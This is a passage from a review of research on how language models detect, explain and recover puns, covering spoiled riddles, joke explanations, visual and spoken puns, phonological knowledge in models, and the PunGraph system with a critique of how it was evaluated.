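People rejected nearly all the spoiled riddles, while o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, accepted nearly all of them. Its response to "What do you call a van that draws maps? Cartographer" was that the riddle made sense because a cartographer is normally a person who makes maps. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 rejected the most spoiled riddles of any model, but it could explain so few of the real ones that this probably reflects a tendency to reject riddles in general.

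The question "Did you get it?" implies that there is something to get, and a model might say yes because it knows what a cartographer is. The same question rarely misled people, but they probably had an advantage. Each volunteer answered 30 riddles and could notice that the answer should begin with the subject, whereas the models had no solved examples.

When Cocchieri and colleagues gave o3-mini five examples, it supplied the correct missing answer to 93.9 per cent of the real riddles, compared with 85.7 per cent for people. It also made valid riddles from a given subject 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.7 per cent for people. So it could follow the rule that the spoiled riddles break, but, at least without examples, it failed to use that rule to reject them.

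A small comparison using recordings also suggests that people and models make opposite mistakes. Su and colleagues played 60 clips to three volunteers, who labelled 42 per cent of them as puns, while the audio version of GPT-4o labelled 87 per cent as puns. Accuracy was similar, at 77 per cent for the volunteers and 73 per cent for the model. People may be better at rejecting false puns partly because they are less inclined to call anything a pun, which also makes them miss some real ones.

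### Explaining four kinds of joke

Tests of joke explanation usually contain only real jokes, so a model is not penalised for treating every text as funny. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, used 600 jokes to test whether the ability to explain puns carries over to other humour. The set contains 150 homographic and 150 homophonic puns from SemEval-2017 and 300 popular jokes from Reddit. Half of the Reddit jokes need only general knowledge, and half are topical, such as one about new Teslas that come "with an Elon Musk" instead of a new-car smell.

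Eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, explained all the jokes. One of the researchers rated each of the 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness. An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both, and as poor otherwise. Two students also rated 320 of the explanations, and the raters agreed on whether an explanation was good or poor in about 80 per cent of cases.

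The models explained homographic puns best, followed by homophonic puns, general Reddit jokes and topical Reddit jokes. GPT-4o did best overall, but no model was reliable on all four kinds. The explanations left out something important more often than they included something false.

Model size made a bigger difference than the kind of joke. In a statistical analysis of the results, the odds of a good explanation were about 5.5 times as high for the larger version of a model as for the smaller one. Topical jokes were only slightly harder than general ones, with coefficients of −0.574 and −0.511. One topical joke was about a new "teenage snack food market" that had paid for a Super Bowl advertisement for Tide detergent. The larger models quoted in the paper identified the reference to teenagers eating laundry pods for a dare. GPT-4o Mini explained it as a joke about teenagers being messy eaters.

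These results make it unlikely that models merely recognise puns without knowing how they work. But the puns came from the most heavily used collection, and Loakman and colleagues think the models had probably already seen most of the jokes. They found few explanations of the jokes online, so the models probably hadn't just memorised the explanations. The study can't show whether a model would explain a joke just as confidently if it no longer worked as a pun, as GPT-4o and o3-mini often did in the other tests.

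### Newer models and puns in pictures

The closest evidence on later models comes from captioned pictures. In *I See What You Did There*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and an image generator to help create 445 visual puns and 890 non-puns. In one pun, two pears hold hands above the caption "We make a great pear". They made the non-puns by either replacing the pun word with a plain description of the other meaning or changing both the word and the pictured object, for example to apples.

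They tested 11 models on three tasks: a yes-or-no judgement, a judgement that also names the two words, and one that also explains the pun. The table shows the results for homophonic puns, in per cent, when the question's wording favoured the answer "pun".

| Model | Puns accepted, yes or no | Non-puns rejected, yes or no | Puns accepted, with explanation | Non-puns rejected, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
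| GPT-5.1 | 93 | 38 | 79 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 33 | 84 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 | 27 | 97 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 13 | 97 | 35 |

In the yes-or-no task, the newer GPT-5.1 was only slightly better than GPT-4o at rejecting non-puns. Rewording the question to lean towards "not a pun" raised GPT-5.1's rejection rate for non-puns from 38 to 58 per cent, and it still accepted 91 per cent of the puns. The older open model LLaVA mostly followed the wording, accepting 97 per cent of the puns when the question leaned towards "pun" and 5 per cent when it leaned towards "not a pun".

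Asking for an explanation helped more than changing the question did. When asked to explain, GPT-5.1 rejected 91 per cent of the non-puns, though it also missed more of the real puns. GPT-4o improved similarly on PunBreak when it had to name the words. Some of the gain may come from other differences in the instructions, because the yes-or-no task included no guidance on what counts as a pun. Even when asked to explain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still accepted about two-thirds of the non-puns.

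Readers may also easily work out the missing pun in some of these non-puns. If the caption under the two pears says that they make a great couple, a reader might still think of "pear" and "pair". The main results include no human scores, so they don't show how often people would see a pun in such cases.

Training can make models much stricter about what they accept as a pun. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on puns and non-puns, using questions that leaned towards either answer. In the explanation task for homophonic puns, the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL rejected 95 per cent of non-puns, up from 21 per cent, but accepted 73 per cent of puns, down from 94 per cent. Its F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.80. The model may partly have learned how the researchers construct non-puns, much as RoBERTa learned the peculiarities of the SemEval texts. Testing it on altered jokes from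 another source, such as PunBreak or Phunny, would show how much of the improvement carries over.

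## The role of sound in puns

To get the joke in "We make a great pear", a reader has to know that "pear" sounds like "pair". People learn this by hearing the words, but a text model has to learn pronunciation from writing.

### Learning pronunciation from text

A text model receives "sail" and "sale" as different tokens, and nothing in the tokens shows that they sound the same. English spelling is only a rough guide to pronunciation, since "night" rhymes with "kite" but "cough" doesn't rhyme with "tough". The model has to rely on indirect evidence in its training text, such as rhyming poems, dictionary entries and explanations of puns.

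The choice between "a" and "an" is another clue, because it depends on the next word's first sound, not its first letter. People write "an hour" but "a university". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested whether three small models had learned this as a general pattern. They trained a simple classifier on each model's numerical representations of words, using only words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". They then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified all 41 correctly for Llama 3.2 3B, 39 of 41 for Qwen2.5 3B and 49 of 50 for Gemma 3 1B.

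The classifier relied on a single direction in those numbers. When the researchers created 500 artificial tokens that varied only along that direction, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an". The same change had a much weaker and less consistent effect when they asked the models whether the made-up noun began with a vowel sound. So a model can use something it has learned about sound when it writes without being able to answer a question about it. The direction may instead represent which article a word takes rather than how it sounds, since Kim and Lee labelled words by whether they appear with "a" or "an" in Wikipedia.

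Tokens can also obscure sounds by splitting words in the middle of a syllable. "Musical" has the syllables "mu", "si" and "cal", but a model might receive it as "mus" and "ical". Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, tested whether a classifier could tell from a model's internal activations if two words rhyme. They used 200 rhyming pairs and 200 non-rhyming pairs, leaving out rhymes with the same last three letters. With activations from the best layer, the classifier was right about 80 per cent of the time for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 66 per cent of the time for GPT-2.

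Putting slashes between the letters, which makes a model read them one by one, raised the best result to 85 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 79 per cent for GPT-2. However, the slashes didn't reliably help when models were asked directly whether words rhymed.

Liao and Shi also found that models represent the number of syllables better in words whose tokens match their syllables. This is partly a result of how the words were grouped, because a word whose tokens match its syllables exactly has the same number of each, so the model only has to count tokens. The advantage was much smaller for whole pronunciations. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B explained at best 39 per cent of the variation in the matching words and 35 per cent in the others.

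### Rhymes and homophones

Text models have learned a fair amount about rhyme. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) identifies an attention head in Llama 3.2 that seems to carry sound information from the word to be rhymed with. In *P-CoT*, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) asked 12 models for words that rhyme with a given word. GPT-4o's suggestions were right 73 per cent of the time for common words and 51 per cent for rare ones, compared with 86 and 60 per cent for people.

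The researchers then wrote a prompt in which a teacher guides a student through three examples. With this prompt, GPT-4o matched the human scores, so it evidently knew more about rhyme than its first answers suggested. Tests of written pronunciation may also understate what models know. Claude 3.5 Sonnet transcribed 52 per cent of common words exactly, and 79 per cent when given three solved examples. The examples probably taught it more about the expected notation than about English.

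Language models are less accurate at finding rhymes in poems than experts or a simpler program. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with experts who had marked the rhymes in 100 English poems. The models' F1 scores were between 0.57 and 0.67, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.88. RhymeTagger, a much simpler program that works from phonetic transcriptions, reached 0.86. The models missed rhymes with different spellings, such as "praise" and "days", and grouped words that only look alike, such as "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone". Some errors had another cause. In one poem, a model paired "head" with "stallion", apparently because it had imposed a common rhyme scheme on the lines.

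Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, tested 17 text models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about sound, music and speech. They report that the models consistently struggled with questions about the sounds of words.

The most useful evidence for puns comes from Chinese, whose characters reveal much less about pronunciation than English letters do. Yue, Shen and Lu (2026), in *Phun-Bench*, gave models 1,684 sentences containing homophonic puns and asked for the pun word and the alternative word. They also tested two intermediate steps separately. In one, the model wrote the pun word in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters. In the other, it recovered the alternative word from the pinyin. The results, in per cent, were:

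| Model | Pun word found | Alternative word recovered | Pinyin correct | Alternative word recovered from pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 96.5 | 53.0 | 94.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 71.2 | 97.0 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.0 | 78.2 | 98.1 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.0 | 81.3 | 96.0 | 97.7 |

GPT-4o nearly always found the pun word and gave its pronunciation correctly, but it often failed to name the other word. If its success rates for finding the pun word, writing the pinyin and working back from the pinyin to the other word are multiplied, the result is 82 per cent, 11 points higher than when it named the other word directly. This calculation assumes that the three steps succeed or fail independently, but it suggests that the model cannot readily go straight from one word to another that sounds like it, and does better when it writes down the sound first.

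Reasoning models often do this unprompted. In another test, Yue and colleagues replaced the characters of four-character idioms with others that sound the same. DeepSeek-R1 recovered 98 per cent of the original idioms and GPT-4o recovered 62 per cent, while people recovered nearly all. Most of these tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the strongest current models, which usually reason before answering, may well do better.

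### Measuring how alike two words sound

A program can also supply the pronunciation. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) describes a system that checks the rhymes in Greek poems written by language models. With the checker, the share of Claude 3.7's poems that were entirely valid rose from 4 to 73 per cent.

Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PunGraph*, apply a similar idea to puns. To measure how alike two words sound, they write both in a phonetic alphabet and calculate:

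similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer phonetic spelling

The edit distance here counts changes to sounds, not letters. "Dragon" and "drag on" each have six sounds and differ only in the second vowel, so their similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. These are the values for some pairs from earlier examples, using British pronunciations and counting each vowel as one sound:

| Pair | Changes | Sounds in the longer word | Similarity |
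|---|---|---|---|
| sail, sale | 0 | 3 | 1.00 |
| dragon, drag on | 1 | 6 | 0.83 |
| tooth, truth | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| orifice, office | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| wyvern, wizen | 2 | 5 | 0.60 |

The first four pairs come from real puns. The last comes from a model's interpretation of the altered "dragon" sentence as a pun, although the human annotators saw no similarity. Its score is only slightly below that of "orifice" and "office", so a single cut-off is unlikely to separate good puns from bad ones.

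PunGraph adjusts the formula by treating some similar sounds as equal. For example, it groups "p", "b" and "m" because speakers make all three with both lips. This helps it find near matches but also gives "pat", "bat" and "mat" a similarity of 1.

### Choosing from a list of words

PunGraph receives a sentence and its pun word, and has to find the alternative word or, for a homographic pun, the two senses. It doesn't detect puns. Its main resource is a graph of 46,208 words with 760,312 links between words that sound alike. The links come from the pronunciation dictionary Unisyn, the similarity formula (with a cut-off of 0.75), and a program that predicts pronunciation from spelling. The graph also contains dictionary senses from WordNet.

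The language model first answers without help. If the system selects that answer for another attempt, the system looks up words linked to the pun word and lists them in a new prompt. In one example, a musician is advised to stay "musically octave". The candidates include "octet", "arctic", "optic" and "active", and the model has to choose "active". The model may suggest its own word if none of the candidates fit. For a homographic pun, the list contains dictionary senses, and the model picks two.

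The COMET models for idioms also received outside knowledge, but they had to identify which facts were relevant. PunGraph makes the task more like a multiple-choice question, with an average of about 31 candidates per homophonic pun in SemEval.

The researchers tested it on SemEval and on WebPun, a new collection of 5,730 puns from two pun websites, nearly nine-tenths of them homophonic. Three language models labelled WebPun, and people reviewed the labels. Agreement was only moderate in a sample of 150 (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.54). The table gives F1 scores for homophonic puns:

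| Model | SemEval, alone | SemEval, with PunGraph | WebPun, alone | WebPun, with PunGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37.5 | 59.2 | 32.6 | 42.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 74.1 | 79.9 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.8 | 83.4 | 74.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | – | 87.6 | – |

The weakest model gained most. With PunGraph, Llama 4 Maverick overtook GPT-4o on SemEval, but it remained 8 points behind on WebPun.

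F1 rose much less for homographic puns. On SemEval, it went from 62.4 to 65.1 for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 83.2 to 85.7 for Qwen-3.5-27B and from 82.0 to 83.4 for Llama 4 Maverick. Accuracy, which requires both senses to be right, rose more, by 11, 7 and 6 points respectively. Qwen-2.5-7B had already given at least one correct sense for 91 per cent of these puns, but both for only 35 per cent. The dictionary therefore seems to have helped with finding the second sense, which doesn't depend on sound.

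To see which sound links mattered, Su and colleagues removed them one source at a time. These are the resulting F1 scores on SemEval's homophonic puns:

| Version | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Full PunGraph | 59.2 | 83.4 |
| Without predicted pronunciations | 54.0 | 77.9 |
| Without links from the formula | 50.6 | 76.8 |
| Without Unisyn | 46.8 | 75.3 |

Removing the Unisyn links did the most damage, and without them Llama 4 Maverick was only 1.5 points better than it was alone.

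### Does PunGraph need the answer key?

The paper says that the system sorts the model's first answers into correct and incorrect, and uses the graph only for the incorrect ones. This requires the right answers, which wouldn't be available in ordinary use, so the system couldn't determine when to try again.

This would make the comparison with the plain models unfair. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 puns right and is told which 60 it got wrong. If it corrects a quarter of those on a second attempt, its score rises to 55 without any graph. It also keeps its 40 correct answers, whereas a system without the answer key might replace some of them with wrong ones.

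One of the paper's results doesn't fit this description. On its own, Qwen-2.5-7B found 35.3 per cent of the alternative words in WebPun, but it found only 32.7 per cent with the version of PunGraph that lacked Unisyn. Retrying only wrong answers couldn't lower the score, so either the procedure differed from the description or the model's first answers varied between runs.

PunGraph could probably work without the answer key on homophonic puns. Its second condition for a retry is that the suggested word's similarity to the pun word is below 0.6. A program can check this without the key, and few correct answers would fail it. For homographic puns, the second condition is a poor match between the model's senses and the dictionary's. A correct sense described in unusual words could fail that check, so the key may matter more there.

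The removal tests provide better evidence that pronunciation helps. Removing the Unisyn links lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's SemEval score by 12 points, and a second attempt alone can't explain that difference because every version presumably had the same opportunity to retry. But the 4-point lead over GPT-4o isn't good evidence that a smaller model with PunGraph is better, because GPT-4o had only one attempt. A fair test would give GPT-4o a second attempt too, and would choose which answers to retry without using the answer key.

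### Puns that models hear

Some newer models take recorded speech as input. In *Words at Play*, Su and colleagues tested ten of them on 4,434 short clips, about a third of which contain no pun. A speech synthesiser read the SemEval texts in 34 voices to make 3,541 of the clips. The rest are recordings of people, some from a pun competition in Texas. The models had to recognise a pun, locate the pun word, and give the alternative word or the two senses.

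The researchers also tested systems that transcribe the speech and pass the text to a language model. For the recordings of people, they compared both approaches with a model given the correct text. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and its audio version, in per cent. It separates homophonic puns whose two words sound identical, like "sail" and "sale", from those whose words only sound similar, like "orifice" and "office".

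| Task | Audio version | Transcription by Whisper, then GPT-4o | GPT-4o with correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pun word | 50.1 | 55.8 | 93.0 |
| Alternative word, identical sound | 76.7 | 84.9 | 93.2 |
| Alternative word, similar sound | 61.0 | 72.2 | 74.9 |
| Both senses, homographic pun | 50.7 | 67.0 | 69.5 |

The audio version did worse on every task. Its score fell as much on homographic puns as on other puns, so ambiguous sounds can't fully explain the drop. It may reason less well about speech than GPT-4o does about text.

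Smaller models benefit more from audio. MiniCPM, with 8.7 billion parameters, named the alternative word for 44 per cent of the similar-sounding puns from audio and 34 per cent from text. For identical-sounding puns, the figures were 55 and 45 per cent. Its score on homographic puns hardly changed. A small Qwen model also did better on both kinds of homophonic pun with audio, although its audio and text versions are different models. The recordings may supply pronunciations that a small text model hasn't learned, which would explain this pattern.

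Speech also removes a clue that readers have. A reader can see from the spelling of "for sail" that something is odd, but a listener hears only "for sale" and has to think of boats without that help. On the synthetic clips with identical-sounding puns, GPT-4o's audio version found roughly the right place 77 per cent of the time but gave the exact pun word only 42 per cent of the time. For homographic puns, whose two meanings share a spelling, the figures were 77 and 68 per cent. Some of the apparent errors on identical-sounding puns may be the other spelling of the word, which the recording can't rule out.

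Su and colleagues also classified the errors of two models, GPT-4o's audio version and the open Omni-R1. On homophonic puns, the most common error was naming the wrong alternative word. In one joke, George Westinghouse is a refrigerator "magnate", and a model answered "entrepreneur" instead of "magnet". It gave a synonym for the word it heard, but the joke needed a word that sounded similar. On homographic puns, the model found only one of the two senses in more than three-quarters of the errors. In a joke about a ceiling fan installer who was always "screwing up", a model suggested "making mistakes" and "causing trouble" but missed the literal meaning involving screws.

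The study's three volunteers gave the right alternative word for 78 per cent of the similar-sounding puns and both senses for 73 per cent of the homographic ones. GPT-4o's audio version scored 53 per cent on both kinds. Hearing a pun therefore removes one difficulty for a model that doesn't know how the words sound, but the model still has to think of the second meaning. Some speech models don't seem to compare the sounds directly. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning of Qwen3-Omni-Flash and found that the model often transcribed the recording and then compared the words in pinyin, much as a text model would.

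### Sound, sense and context

Failures are most clearly due to sound when a model finds the pun word but can't name the word it alludes to. GPT-4o often failed this way on the Chinese puns, and using a written pronunciation as an intermediate step helped. PunGraph's gains on English homophonic puns also suggest that sound is the difficulty, even if the retries exaggerate those gains.

When models fail on homographic puns, they usually identify one meaning of the word and miss the other. Both readings use the same word, so knowing its pronunciation doesn't help, but a list of its dictionary senses can help them identify the missing meaning.

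Models have trouble using context to choose the right word or sense in both homographic and homophonic puns. When Qwen-2.5-7B used PunGraph, choosing the wrong candidate accounted for 91.5 per cent of its remaining failures on homographic puns. This was also the main cause of failure on homophonic puns, where the right word was missing from the list of candidates in only 19 per cent of failures.

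Context is also the main problem when models accept broken puns such as "brag gone". Better knowledge of pronunciation wouldn't prevent this error and might encourage it, since a model given 30 similar-sounding words can nearly always base an explanation on one of them. PunGraph has been tested only on real puns, so the obvious next experiment is to give it the broken ones and let it answer that no candidate works.
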